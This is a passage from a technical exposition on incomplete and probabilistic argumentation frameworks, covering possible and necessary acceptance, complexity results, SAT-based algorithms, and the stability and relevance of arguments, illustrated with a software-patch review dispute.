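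The independence assumption can matter more than the individual probabilities. Suppose only one engineer knows that part of the code and will raise either both A and D or neither. A and D each still have probability 1/2, but C is never in. If instead exactly one of them will come up, C is in with probability 1/2.

Any incomplete framework becomes a probabilistic one if we give each uncertain element a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Baumeister and colleagues warn that this suggests more precise knowledge than anyone may have. Whatever probabilities we choose, an argument is possibly accepted exactly when its probability of acceptance is above 0, and necessarily accepted exactly when that probability is 1. Converting a probabilistic framework into an incomplete one discards the probabilities.

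When a completion has several extensions, the probability that an argument b is accepted can be defined in more than one way. *Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally likely completions. One has three complete extensions, only one of which contains b, and the other has a single complete extension, which does not contain b. The probability that b is credulously accepted, meaning that it is in at least one extension, is 1/2. The probability that it is skeptically accepted, meaning that it is in every extension, is 0. Alfano and colleagues instead divide each completion's probability evenly among its extensions, which gives 1/6. They also prove that computing this probability is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, even for graphs without cycles, where any single completion is easy to evaluate.

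The probability that an argument is present differs from the probability that its statement is true. For example, an opponent may be certain to raise an objection that is probably false. Baumeister and colleagues distinguish models of uncertain graphs from models that use probabilities to represent degrees of belief in arguments. The two kinds of model look similar mathematically but serve different purposes.

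### Replacing one kind of uncertainty with another

The basic model allows both arguments and attacks to be uncertain, but one kind of uncertainty is enough. Alfano and colleagues show how to rewrite any incomplete framework so that only its arguments, or only its attacks, are uncertain.

A chain of definite attacks can replace an uncertain attack such as (D, A). The chain runs from D to u, from u to v and from v to A, where u is a new definite argument and v is a new uncertain one. If v is present and D is in, then u is out, v is in and A is out, just as under a direct attack. If v is absent, D has no effect on A.

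An uncertain argument A can be made definite by adding a definite argument w that nothing attacks and an uncertain attack from w to A. When that attack is present, A is out and affects the other arguments no more than if it were missing. The same w can be used for every uncertain argument.

A third rewriting confines all uncertainty to unattacked arguments. To make an uncertain argument A definite, it adds an uncertain argument s, a definite argument t, and definite attacks from s to t and from t to A. When s is present, t is out and A depends only on its original attackers. When s is absent, t is in and A is out.

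In each case the extensions match those of the original framework once we delete the helper arguments. This holds for grounded, complete, preferred and stable semantics, so a program that handles only uncertain arguments can also handle uncertain attacks. But several completions of the new framework may correspond to one completion of the original. When A, D and (D, A) are all uncertain, C is accepted in two of the patch's five completions. After the rewriting that leaves only attacks uncertain, C is accepted in three of eight. The share of completions in which a claim is accepted therefore depends partly on how the framework is written, which makes it a poor substitute for a probability.

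### Uncertain preferences

Attacks can also be uncertain because nobody knows which of two arguments is stronger. In ASPIC+, which builds arguments from premises and rules, many attacks fail if the attacker is strictly less preferred than the part of the argument it targets. Uncertainty about preferences can therefore make it unclear whether an attack succeeds. Yuste-Ginel asks which abstract model represents this uncertainty.

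We may not know which of two arguments with opposite conclusions is preferred, if either. If one is strictly preferred, only its attack succeeds. If they are equally preferred or incomparable, both attacks succeed. An OR dependency can represent this uncertainty because at least one attack succeeds in every case. Independent uncertain attacks can't, because they allow both attacks to fail.

An OR dependency is not always enough. Suppose one argument is for p, a second is for not-p, and a third is for q, based on p. An attack on p is then also an attack on the third argument. Suppose also that p is either preferred to not-p or tied with it. The attacks by not-p on the other two arguments both succeed if there is a tie and both fail if p is preferred. Linking these attacks requires an IMPLY dependency. IMPLY alone is not enough either, because it cannot handle the first example.

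Yuste-Ginel conjectures that OR dependencies between opposite attacks and IMPLY dependencies between single attacks are enough for all uncertain preferences. The paper proves that the dependencies it identifies always hold, but not that they are the only ones. Unrestricted dependencies are certainly enough, since they can describe any finite set of graphs with the same arguments. For uncertain rules and premises, implications between arguments are enough.

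Not all uncertain attacks can come from uncertain preferences. The simplest case is a single argument that may or may not attack itself. No argument is strictly less preferred than itself, so no change in preferences could make the attack fail. The first example matters more to someone building a graph. If the doubt is about which evidence is stronger, marking each attack as separately uncertain adds completions that no ranking of the evidence could produce.

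### Arguments missing from the list

All these models require a complete list of the arguments and attacks that might exist. Baumeister and colleagues describe an incomplete framework as representing a "finite universe of possible worlds", and any argument or attack left out of the graph is treated as known not to exist.

Suppose the reviewer lists A as uncertain but has never thought about batch mode. The framework then has two completions, and C is accepted whenever A is present. A colleague who checks the code and confirms A will conclude that the patch is safe, because the analysis assumes that objection D doesn't exist when in fact nobody has thought of it.

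The richer models are still limited to listed arguments. Dependencies and constraints only remove completions, and a conflict of unknown direction still connects two listed arguments. In a probabilistic framework, the probabilities of the completions add up to 1, so a graph with an unlisted argument has probability 0.

If the reviewer adds a placeholder, "there is some further objection", as an uncertain argument against each listed argument, then every listed argument is out in at least one completion and none is necessarily accepted. To get useful results, the reviewer has to decide where further objections are plausible, which again takes knowledge from outside the graph.

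## Possible and necessary acceptance

When A and D are uncertain, the patch has four completions. C is accepted in one of them and B in the other three, so both are possibly but not necessarily accepted.

The patch graph has no cycles, so each completion has exactly one extension. With cycles, a completion can have several, and someone asking whether a claim is accepted has to choose between some and all completions, and between some and all extensions. *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe, 2018) defined the four resulting questions.

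| | X is in at least one extension | X is in every extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In at least one completion | possible credulous acceptance | possible skeptical acceptance |
| In every completion | necessary credulous acceptance | necessary skeptical acceptance |

Baumeister and colleagues call a claim that fails the test of possible credulous acceptance a hopeless case. Necessary skeptical acceptance guarantees that the claim is accepted however the uncertainty is settled. If the uncertain elements are moves that the claim's defender can choose to make, the defender can test for possible skeptical acceptance to learn whether some choice of moves puts the claim in every extension. If an opponent or chance settles them, the defender needs necessary acceptance, either credulous or skeptical.

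All four questions concern definite arguments. An uncertain argument is missing from some completion, so it is never necessarily accepted. We can check whether it is possibly accepted by treating it as definite and asking the same question.

Alfano and colleagues give an example in which possible and necessary acceptance differ. Five people have been invited to a party. Alice will come if Bob, David and Erik stay away, Bob will come if Alice and Erik stay away, Carl will come if Alice and David stay away, and David will come if Bob and Carl stay away. Each person's attendance is an argument, attacked by the attendance of everyone that person avoids. Erik hasn't decided whether to come, so his is the only uncertain argument. If he stays away, the only preferred extension is {Bob, Carl}. If he comes, there are two, {Carl, Erik} and {David, Erik}.

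| Guest | Possible credulous | Possible skeptical | Necessary credulous | Necessary skeptical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | no | no | no | no |
| Bob | yes | yes | no | no |
| Carl | yes | yes | yes | no |
| David | yes | no | no | no |

Bob's row shows that possible skeptical acceptance doesn't imply necessary credulous acceptance. The reverse implication fails too. Nothing in the Nixon example is uncertain, so its only completion is the graph itself, where the Republican argument is credulously but not skeptically accepted.

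The table doesn't show that Bob's attendance is settled once Erik answers, whatever the answer is, while Carl's is still open if Erik comes. Alfano and colleagues call an argument functional if, in every completion, either all extensions contain it or all extensions attack it. Alice and Bob are functional, and Carl and David are not. Being functional is a weaker condition than having the same status in every completion. Only Alice meets the stronger condition, so a party planner can settle her attendance without waiting for Erik.

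### Completions without a stable extension

Baumeister and colleagues return to their seven-argument example without a stable extension, this time treating a and g as uncertain. The definite attacks are:

- a attacks b
- b and c attack each other
- c attacks e, e attacks d, and d attacks both c and f
- g attacks e and itself

The attack from f to d is uncertain. Both of its endpoints are definite, so it can vary freely, and there are eight completions.

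| a | g | Attack (f, d) | Preferred extensions | Stable extensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| present | present | present | {a, c, f} | none |
| present | present | absent | {a} | none |
| present | absent | present | {a, c, f} | {a, c, f} |
| present | absent | absent | {a} | none |
| absent | present | present | {c, f} and {b, f} | none |
| absent | present | absent | {b} | none |
| absent | absent | present | {b, e, f} and {c, f} | {b, e, f} and {c, f} |
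| absent | absent | absent | {b, e, f} | {b, e, f} |

Under preferred semantics, d is not possibly accepted, either credulously or skeptically, because no preferred extension of any completion contains it. Argument b is possibly skeptically accepted, because two completions each have a single preferred extension that contains b. None of the five definite arguments is necessarily accepted in either sense, since {a} is the only preferred extension of two completions.

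Under stable semantics, f counts as necessarily skeptically accepted because every stable extension in the table contains it. But five of the eight completions have no stable extension, so f is skeptically accepted in those only trivially. In four of the five, the self-attacking g prevents a stable extension. In the fifth, a defeats b, which leaves c, e and d in a cycle of three attacks.

The possible version has a worse problem. If a single completion has no stable extensions, every argument in that completion is vacuously skeptically accepted. This makes d possibly skeptically accepted, even though no stable extension of any completion contains it. Every other definite argument in the example is also possibly skeptically accepted for the same reason.

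Baumeister and colleagues remove the oddity by adding an existence condition, which Dunne and Wooldridge had earlier proposed for ordinary frameworks. The possible version requires a completion that has at least one stable extension and whose stable extensions all contain X. The necessary version requires this of every completion. With the condition, f is still possibly accepted because of the third row, but it is no longer necessarily accepted. Argument d is neither possibly nor necessarily accepted.

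Under this condition, a claim can fail the necessary test because of a part of the graph that has nothing to do with it. Suppose we add to any incomplete framework an uncertain argument that attacks only itself. Some completions then have no stable extension, so no claim can pass the test, however well supported it is. The condition is also hard to check. *Complexity of Possible and Necessary Existence Problems in Abstract Argumentation* (Skiba, Neugebauer and Rothe) shows that deciding whether every completion has a stable extension is Π2-complete. Preferred semantics avoids the problem because preferred extensions always exist.

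### The complexity of the four questions

Baumeister and colleagues determined how hard each question is. Each is complete for the class shown.

| Semantics | Possible credulous | Necessary credulous | Possible skeptical | Necessary skeptical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | NP | coNP | NP | coNP |
| Stable | NP | Π2 | Σ2 | coNP |
| Stable, with the existence condition | NP | Π2 | Σ2 | Π2 |
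| Preferred | NP | Π2 | Σ3 | Π2 |

We can find the upper bounds by writing each question as a chain of the quantifiers "there is" and "for every". Possible acceptance begins with "there is a completion", and necessary acceptance begins with "for every completion". Credulous acceptance then adds "there is a set of arguments", and skeptical acceptance adds "for every set of arguments". Two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge into one, because choosing a completion and then a set is the same as choosing the pair.

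Stable semantics is the simplest case because it is quick to check whether a set is a stable extension. Possible credulous acceptance has two existential quantifiers, which merge into one, so the problem is in NP. Necessary skeptical acceptance has two universal quantifiers, which also merge, so it is in coNP. The other two problems each mix the two kinds of quantifier, which can't be merged, so necessary credulous acceptance is in Π2 and possible skeptical acceptance is in Σ2.

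For skeptical acceptance, the existence condition adds the requirement that there is an extension. In the possible version, "there is an extension" merges with the "there is a completion" at the front, so the complexity class stays the same. In the necessary version, it follows "for every completion" and cannot merge, which raises the complexity from coNP to Π2. The condition changes nothing for credulous acceptance, which already requires an extension that contains X.

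Under grounded semantics, each completion has exactly one extension, which the usual iteration computes in polynomial time. The only quantifier left is the one over completions, so the possible acceptance questions are in NP and the necessary ones are in coNP.

Preferred semantics needs more care because checking that a set is preferred is a coNP problem. For credulous acceptance, we can avoid this check by looking for an admissible set that contains X, as on an ordinary graph, so the complexity classes are the same as under stable semantics.

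Skeptical acceptance on an ordinary graph has the form "for every set, there is a larger set", and in 2018 Baumeister and colleagues put a quantifier over completions in front of it. Necessary skeptical acceptance adds "for every completion", which merges with "for every set", so the problem stays in Π2. Possible skeptical acceptance adds "there is a completion" instead, giving "there is a completion such that for every set there is a larger set", which has three alternating quantifiers and so has the form of Σ3.

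Baumeister and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which shows that the third level isn't just a result of how the question is written. They translate logical formulas with three groups of variables into incomplete frameworks, with an argument T that stands for "the formula is true". The choice of completion sets the values of the first group. Two arguments that attack each other represent each variable in the second group, so each preferred extension contains exactly one of them, which sets the variable's value. A self-attacking argument attacks all the arguments for the third group, and T is the only other argument that attacks it, so an admissible set can contain values for the third group only if it also contains T. If some choice of values for the second group leaves no values for the third that make the formula true, there is a preferred extension without T. T is therefore possibly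 skeptically accepted exactly when the first group can be given values such that, whatever values the second group takes, some values for the third make the formula true.

### Why grounded acceptance becomes hard

When some elements are uncertain, we can still check any one completion quickly with the iteration for the grounded extension, but the iteration doesn't help us choose which completion to check. Baumeister and colleagues show that this choice can be as hard as satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

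Take the formula "(p or q) and (not p or not q)", which is true when exactly one of p and q is. The translation builds a graph in four layers:

1. For each variable there is an uncertain argument, a "switch", that nothing attacks. The switch for p attacks the argument "not-p", and "not-p" attacks the argument "p".
2. For each clause, meaning each bracketed part, there is an objection that the clause fails. The arguments that would make the clause true attack this objection. So "p" and "q" attack the first objection, and "not-p" and "not-q" attack the second.
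3. Both objections attack T, the argument that the formula is true.
4. T attacks U, the argument that the formula is false.

If the switch for p is present, "p" is in and "not-p" is out, and if it is absent, the reverse holds. Each completion therefore corresponds to one assignment of truth values. T is in exactly when every objection has an accepted attacker, that is, when the assignment makes every clause true. In this example, T is accepted in two of the four completions.

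In general, T is possibly accepted exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so possible acceptance is NP-complete. U is necessarily accepted exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, so necessary acceptance is coNP-complete.

This graph has no cycles, so all the semantics agree on it, yet the problem is still hard. The difficulty comes from the switch for p, which affects both clauses and must be set the same way for both. Ruling out cycles lowers possible skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics from the third level of the polynomial hierarchy to NP, but no further.

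### A rule for trees

If the branches of a dispute share nothing, we can answer both questions with a simple calculation that follows directly from the definitions. Suppose the claim is definite and every other argument attacks exactly one argument, so the graph is a tree with the claim at its root. Suppose also that each uncertain element can be present or absent independently of the others. For each argument X, we ask whether it can be in and whether it can be out, considering only completions that contain X.

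- X can be in exactly when each of its attackers can be made harmless. An attacker can be made harmless if it is uncertain, if its attack on X is uncertain, or if it can be out.
- X can be out exactly when at least one of its attackers can be in.

The claim is possibly accepted if it can be in, and necessarily accepted if it cannot be out. To decide both, we start from the arguments without attackers, which can be in and cannot be out, and work towards the claim. Credulous and skeptical acceptance coincide because a tree has no cycles.

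The rule works because, without cycles, X is in exactly when no argument that is in attacks it. One such attacker is enough to make X out, so we include an attacker and its attack on X, and choose the rest of its branch so that the attacker is in. To make X in, we have to ensure that no attacker is both in and attacking X. We can do this for all the attackers at once because their branches share no elements, so a choice in one branch doesn't restrict the choices in another.

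In this example, the patch dispute includes the second reply to the crash report, G ("The crash report came from an older version"), and the second objection to the patch, E ("It deletes saved settings"). C and B are definite, and the other four arguments are uncertain.

| Argument | Attackers | Can it be in? | Can it be out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | none | yes | no |
| G | none | yes | no |
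| E | none | yes | no |
| A | D | yes, if D is absent | yes, since D can be in |
| B | A, G | yes, if A and G are absent | yes, since A and G can each be in |
| C | B, E | yes, since B can be out and E can be absent | yes, since B and E can each be in |

C is possibly but not necessarily accepted. Finding this takes six rows instead of a check of 16 completions, and with 100 uncertain arguments it would take about a hundred rows instead of a check of 2^100 completions. The calculation takes linear time because it uses each attack once. If the reviewer now confirms D and rules out G, A can no longer be in, so B can no longer be out, and so C can no longer be in.

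The same calculation works with probabilities if the uncertain elements are independent. Given that X is present, the probability that it is in is the product of 1 − abc over its attackers, where a is the probability that the attacker is present, b is the probability that its attack is present, and c is the probability that the attacker is in, given that it is present. For the original patch dispute, where A and D are each present with probability 1/2, this gives 1 for D, 1/2 for A, 3/4 for B and, as before, 1/4 for C.

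### Where the rule fails

The rule can fail when two branches share an argument. Suppose B and E are both definite objections to the patch. Argument K, "A backup restores the settings", attacks E. The only uncertain argument is S, "The release runs in strict mode, which rejects empty input and skips backups". S attacks B because strict mode rejects empty input, and it attacks K because strict mode skips backups.

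- If S is present, B and K are out. Nothing then answers E, so E is in and C is out.
- If S is absent, nothing answers B, so B is in and C is out.

C is therefore rejected in both completions, yet the rule implies that C can be in. B can be out when S is present, and E can be out when S is absent. The rule combines these two possibilities, although no completion has S both present and absent.

In effect, the rule gives each branch its own copy of S and lets the copies vary separately. If the graph has no cycles, this adds impossible cases but never removes a real one, so a verdict of "necessarily accepted" or "cannot be accepted" is still correct, while "possibly accepted" may be wrong. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes a fast approximation with a similar one-sided error for arguments built from premises and rules. It sometimes treats a settled verdict as unsettled,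 but never the reverse.

A shared argument causes no difficulty if all its paths to the claim have an even number of attacks, or all have an odd number. Including it can only help the claim if the number is even, and can only hurt it if the number is odd. When every uncertain element either can only help or can only hurt, checking two completions of an acyclic graph is enough. The claim is possibly accepted exactly when it is accepted in the completion that includes everything that helps and nothing that hurts. It is necessarily accepted exactly when it is accepted in the completion that includes everything that hurts and nothing that helps. S breaks this condition because it is two attacks from C through B and three through K and E, which makes it controversial in Dung's sense. The switches in the translation of formulas also break it whenever a variable appears both with and without "not".

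The rule also fails when uncertain elements depend on each other, even on a tree. If a bug report describes one fault, and exactly one of B and E is present, C is rejected in both completions. Applying the rule would leave out both objections and give the result that C can be in.

When a graph is nearly a tree, its arguments can be arranged in small overlapping groups that form a tree. Popescu and Wallner (2024) use this arrangement in *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* to compute the probability that a given set of arguments is a complete extension. Their algorithm goes through the groups and keeps track of the possible states of the arguments that neighbouring groups share, so it never combines two different states of the same argument. Its running time grows quickly with the size of the groups. It solved some frameworks with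 up to 750 arguments, depending on how the attacks were arranged.

### Turning the questions into formulas

For general graphs, the most developed method translates the question into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. *Deciding Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, by Niskanen, Neugebauer and colleagues, introduced this method, and Baumeister and colleagues extended it to all the questions in the table above.

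The formula has three kinds of variables. They record whether each argument is present, whether each attack is present, and whether each argument belongs to the extension. Under stable semantics, the formula states the following conditions:

1. Every definite argument is present, every definite attack is present if its endpoints are, and no absent argument is in the extension.
2. If two arguments and an attack between them are present, the extension doesn't contain both arguments.
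3. If an argument is present but not in the extension, some argument in the extension attacks it.

To test whether C is possibly credulously accepted, we add the condition that C is in the extension. For the patch, the solver can then work out everything else. Condition 2 keeps B out of the extension. Condition 3 then requires something in the extension to attack B, and only A can, so A is present and in the extension. D must be absent, because if it were present, condition 2 would keep it out of the extension and condition 3 would require an attacker of D, but D has none. The solution gives the only completion in which C is accepted, along with its extension.

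To test whether C is necessarily skeptically accepted, we instead add the condition that C is not in the extension. Any solution is then a counterexample, so C passes the test only if there are no solutions. The patch has three solutions, one for each of the other completions, so C is not necessarily skeptically accepted.

For preferred semantics and credulous acceptance, condition 3 is replaced by the requirement that the extension defends its members. For grounded semantics, extra variables record which arguments each round of the iteration adds. With n arguments, n/2 rounds (rounded up) are enough, and a chain such as the patch dispute needs all of them. Necessary acceptance under grounded semantics is equivalent to necessary skeptical acceptance under complete semantics, so the solver only has to look for a completion with a complete extension that lacks the argument.

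Dependencies are easy to add here, unlike in the tree rule. For example, "if D is present, so is A" adds one condition to the formula.

### Searching with counterexamples

A single formula of reasonable size is not enough for questions on the second and third levels, unless those levels turn out to be no harder than the first. Baumeister and colleagues therefore call the solver repeatedly, in a method known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. To test whether X is possibly skeptically accepted under stable semantics, with the existence condition, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

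1. Ask the solver for a completion with a stable extension that contains X. If there is none, the answer is no.
2. Keep that completion fixed and ask for a stable extension without X. If there is none, the answer is yes.
3. Otherwise, add a condition that excludes this completion, and return to step 1.

In the party example, the stable and preferred extensions are the same. Suppose we check Carl, and the solver first returns the completion in which Erik comes, with the extension {Carl, Erik}. Step 2 finds {David, Erik}, which lacks Carl, so the algorithm excludes this completion. The solver then returns the completion in which Erik stays away, with the extension {Bob, Carl}. This completion has no other stable extension, so the answer is yes.

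To decide necessary credulous acceptance, the algorithm first looks for a completion with an extension that lacks X, then for an extension of the same completion that contains X. If the second search fails, the answer is no. Under stable semantics, a completion with no stable extension also makes the answer no. The first step cannot find such completions, so the algorithm needs a final check for them.

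Possible skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics also requires an inner search. After finding an extension without X, the algorithm enlarges it as far as possible without adding X. It then checks whether the resulting set is part of a larger extension that includes X. If not, the set is a preferred extension without X, so the algorithm excludes the completion. If so, the algorithm rules out the set and all its subsets as counterexamples for this completion and looks for another extension without X.

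Excluding one completion at a time could take 2^n rounds for n uncertain arguments. Baumeister and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by excluding at once every completion they can identify as having the same counterexample. In the example with eight completions, {b, e, f} is stable when a, g and the uncertain attack are all absent. It stays stable if the attack from f to d is added, because d is already outside the set. If k uncertain attacks are absent and all target arguments outside the extension, one condition excludes all 2^k ways of adding them. Similarly, an admissible or stable set remains so if an uncertain argument outside it is removed, or if an uncertain argument that it definitely attacks is added. Preferred extensions are less robust, because removing an undecided argument may break a cycle of odd length and allow the extension to grow.

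### Run times

Baumeister and colleagues tested their program on graphs from a 2017 competition for argumentation solvers. They randomly made arguments, attacks or both uncertain, with a probability of 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent, and randomly chose the argument to test. This gave 4,200 incomplete frameworks for each of two benchmark sets. The program had 900 seconds for each framework. For comparison, they ran a leading solver for ordinary frameworks on one completion after another until the answer was clear.

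| Question | Complexity | Timeouts, one completion at a time | Timeouts, SAT-based program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary acceptance, grounded | coNP | 329 | 19 |
| Possible credulous, preferred | NP | 2,631 | 121 |
| Possible credulous, stable | NP | 2,874 | 111 |
| Necessary skeptical, stable | coNP | 2,301 | 192 |
| Necessary credulous, preferred | Π2 | 985 | 409 |
| Necessary credulous, stable | Π2 | 852 | 559 |
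| Possible skeptical, stable with existence | Σ2 | 3,049 | 603 |
| Possible skeptical, preferred | Σ3 | 3,001 | 822 |

The SAT-based program left under 5 percent of the frameworks unsolved for each of the NP and coNP questions in the table, and about 20 percent for the hardest question. These figures are not directly comparable, because the NP and coNP questions used one benchmark set and the rest used the other. Going through completions did best on necessary credulous acceptance, probably because many of the answers were no, and a single completion in which acceptance fails is enough to prove a no.

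More uncertainty didn't slow down the first-level questions. Necessary acceptance under grounded semantics took around 10 seconds on average at every setting, and the others were faster on average than on the original graphs, probably because extra freedom makes it easier to find a solution to the formula. Among the solved cases, the share of arguments that were possibly credulously accepted under preferred semantics rose from 35 percent with no uncertainty to 71 percent when 20 percent of the elements were uncertain. Over the same range, the share that were necessarily skeptically accepted under stable semantics fell from 56 to 21 percent.

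On the second and third levels, run times rose with uncertainty. Excluding many completions at once let the program solve many frameworks that otherwise exceeded the time limit. Average times for the third-level question were similar to those on the second level, despite the gap in worst-case complexity.

In the tests that gave good results for grounded semantics, only 6 to 8 percent of the arguments were necessarily accepted, so the program usually had to find one counterexample and seldom had to prove that none existed. The tests also covered at most 20 percent uncertainty, placed at random and without dependencies, whereas half of the arguments in the patch dispute are uncertain.

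## When further information can no longer change the verdict

A reviewer who is unsure about both A and D may need to settle only one. Suppose the documentation says that batch mode skips all input checks, which confirms D. If the patch has an earlier check, D defeats the argument that relies on that check. If the patch has no earlier check, the crash report is unanswered. C is out in both cases, so the reviewer can reject the patch without searching the code for the check.

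### Stability

In *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (2024), Odekerken, Borg and Bex call a definite argument stable if it has the same status in every completion. They define stability separately for each status, so C is stably out, for example, if it is out in every completion. This sense of "stable" is unrelated to stable extensions. Mailly and Rossit, who brought the idea to incomplete frameworks in 2020, suggested that negotiating software could use it to determine when to stop bargaining and accept an offer.

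An argument is stably in exactly when it is necessarily accepted, whether acceptance is credulous or skeptical. Stability also covers the other two labels, which someone needs when deciding whether to continue an inquiry. C is not necessarily accepted either before or after the reviewer confirms D, but further investigation is pointless only after the confirmation. In the party example, Alice is stably out because every preferred extension contains someone who keeps her away, whether or not Erik comes.

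The status of C depends as follows on what the reviewer knows about A and D.

| | D unknown | D present | D absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A unknown | open | stably out | open |
| A present | open | stably out | stably in |
| A absent | stably out | stably out | stably out |

One fact can be enough to reject the patch, but accepting it always takes two: A must be present and D must be absent.

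### Relevance

While the verdict is still open, the reviewer needs to know which questions are worth asking. Odekerken, Borg and Bex define relevance in three steps:

1. A partial completion settles some of the uncertain elements, possibly none or all of them, and leaves the rest uncertain. The nine cells of the table are the partial completions of the patch dispute.
2. A partial completion is minimal for a status if the argument stably has that status in it, but not in any partial completion that settles only some of the same elements in the same way.
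3. Adding an uncertain element U is relevant for the status if U is definitely present in at least one minimal partial completion. Removing U is relevant if U is absent from at least one.

For C to be in, the only minimal partial completion has A present and D absent, so adding A and removing D are relevant. For C to be out, there are two minimal partial completions, one with D present and A unknown and one with A absent and D unknown, so adding D and removing A are relevant. The reviewer should therefore ask about both A and D, although the first answer may make the second question unnecessary.

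Odekerken, Borg and Bex also prove a simpler test for relevance. Adding U is relevant for a status exactly when we can settle all the other elements so that the argument has that status with U but not without it. Removing U is relevant when we can settle them so that the argument has the status without U but not with it. This applies the but-for test to every completion, not just to one finished graph. D passes because, when A is present, C is in without D and out with it.

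An argument is stable exactly when no uncertain element is relevant to any of its possible statuses. If an argument has different statuses in two completions, we can turn one completion into the other by changing one uncertain element at a time. The argument's status must change at some step, and the element changed at that step is relevant. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (Xiong and Zhang, 2025) proves a version of this result for sets of arguments.

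An element can affect much of the graph and still be irrelevant to the claim. In the strict-mode example, whether S is present changes the labels of B, K and E, but C is out in both completions, so the reviewer can reject the patch without finding out whether the release runs in strict mode.

No element is relevant for "in" if C is already stably in or if C can never be in. A reviewer who looks only for ways to accept the claim can therefore misread an empty list of relevant elements, and has to compute C's current status to tell the two cases apart.

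### Choosing among relevant questions

The larger version of the patch dispute has four uncertain arguments: A, D, the second reply to the crash report (G), and the objection about deleted settings (E). C is accepted exactly when E is absent and B is successfully answered, either by G or by A when D is absent. All four are relevant at the start.

Relevance has to be computed again after each answer, because answers change what is relevant. If the reviewer confirms E, C is stably out and the inquiry is over. If the reviewer confirms G instead, B is out whatever happens to A and D, so only E still matters.

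Relevance also doesn't determine which question to ask first. Suppose each of the four arguments is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A reviewer who asks about E, then G, then A, then D, and stops as soon as C is stable, needs 1.875 questions on average. A reviewer who starts with D needs at least 2.625 on average, because no answer about D settles the verdict on its own. To find a good order, the reviewer needs probabilities and, if some questions are harder to answer than others, an estimate of how much effort each question takes.

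### Complexity of stopping and of asking

Odekerken, Borg and Bex determine how hard it is to find an argument's status in an ordinary framework and to decide stability and relevance in an incomplete one. Each problem is complete for the complexity class shown. Π3 is the counterpart of Σ3, and its chain of quantifiers begins with "for every".

| Semantics and status | Status | Stability | Relevance |
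| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded, any label | P | coNP | NP |
| Preferred, in or out, credulous | NP | Π2 | Σ2 |
| Preferred, in or out, skeptical | Π2 | Π2 | Σ3 |
| Preferred, undecided, credulous | Σ2 | Π3 | Σ3 |
| Preferred, undecided, skeptical | coNP | coNP | Σ2 |

Under grounded semantics, a single completion can disprove stability or prove relevance. C is not stably in if there is a completion where it is not in, and U is relevant if C's status depends on U in at least one completion.

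Deciding relevance here is at least as hard as deciding stability, as a small graph shows. Let B be the only attacker of C, and let A and G be the only attackers of B. A is definite, but whether it is accepted depends on a large, uncertain part of the graph. G is uncertain and has no attackers. C is accepted whenever A is accepted or G is present. Confirming G is therefore relevant for accepting C exactly when A is not accepted in some completion, so a method for deciding relevance can also be used to decide whether A's acceptance is stable.

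For skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, finding a useful question (relevance) is one level harder in the polynomial hierarchy than knowing that one may stop (stability). Skeptical acceptance starts with "for every set". Stability puts "for every completion" in front, and the two merge into a single quantifier, as they do for necessary acceptance. Relevance puts "there is a completion" in front instead, which can't merge with "for every set" and so adds a quantifier alternation.

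Finding the useful questions also takes more computation than checking stability, even when the two problems are at the same complexity level. A reviewer can decide whether to stop by running one stability test per status. Listing all the useful questions for a status may take two tests for each of the n uncertain elements, one for adding it and one for removing it.

Odekerken built on this analysis with algorithms in *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2024). Under grounded semantics, the but-for test can be written as a single formula for a SAT solver. The formula describes two copies of a completion that differ only in whether U is present, and requires C to have the desired status in exactly one of them. If U is D, both copies must include A, because without A the verdict on C is the same in each.

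### Sets of arguments and strong relevance

Xiong and Zhang ask when a whole set of arguments is certain to be an extension. A set either is an extension or isn't, so adding an element is relevant for making the set an extension exactly when removing that element is relevant for preventing it.

They also introduce strong relevance. A change is relevant if some route to a stable verdict needs it, and strongly relevant if every route does. In the patch dispute, {A, C} is the grounded extension only if A is present and D is absent, so adding A and removing D are both strongly relevant to establishing that it is. To establish that {A, C} is not the grounded extension, the reviewer can either confirm D or rule out A, so neither is strongly relevant. Strongly relevant questions are a natural place to start when someone needs a particular outcome, because a single unfavourable answer rules it out.

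Working with sets makes the computation easier. Xiong and Zhang show that relevance and strong relevance are both in P for admissible sets, complete extensions and stable extensions. For example, a set S is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. Suppose that only attacks are uncertain and that the status of S is still open. Confirming an uncertain attack from S on an outside argument b is then relevant exactly when no member of S definitely attacks b. Ruling out an uncertain attack between two members of S is also relevant. No other uncertain attack is relevant. A program can check these conditions by looking at each attack's immediate surroundings.

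For preferred extensions, deciding relevance is again on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because checking that a set is preferred requires ruling out larger admissible sets that contain it. For grounded extensions, Xiong and Zhang show that deciding relevance is in NP, but they do not find a fast method.

These faster tests are of limited use to a judge who has to rule on a single claim. If G is added to A, B and C, the grounded extension changes from {A, C} to {A, C, G}, but C is still accepted.

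### Arguments built from rules

In many inquiries the uncertain items are facts, and one fact can create several arguments. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, therefore define stability and relevance for ASPIC+, the system of premises and rules that Prakken used in his objection to adding arguments one at a time. Their version has three parts:

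- a knowledge base of observations, which count as certain
- defeasible rules, which may differ in strength
- a list of queryable statements, which an investigator could still add to the knowledge base as observations

Adding any consistent set of queryable statements to the knowledge base gives a future theory. A conclusion is stable if its status under grounded semantics is the same in every future theory. Its status is unsatisfiable if there is no argument for it, defended if the grounded extension contains an argument for it, out if there are arguments for it but the grounded extension defeats them all, and blocked otherwise.

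Their main example concerns a suspicious web shop and uses four rules of equal strength:

1. If the shop's address resembles that of a popular shop, it is usually a deliberate misspelling.
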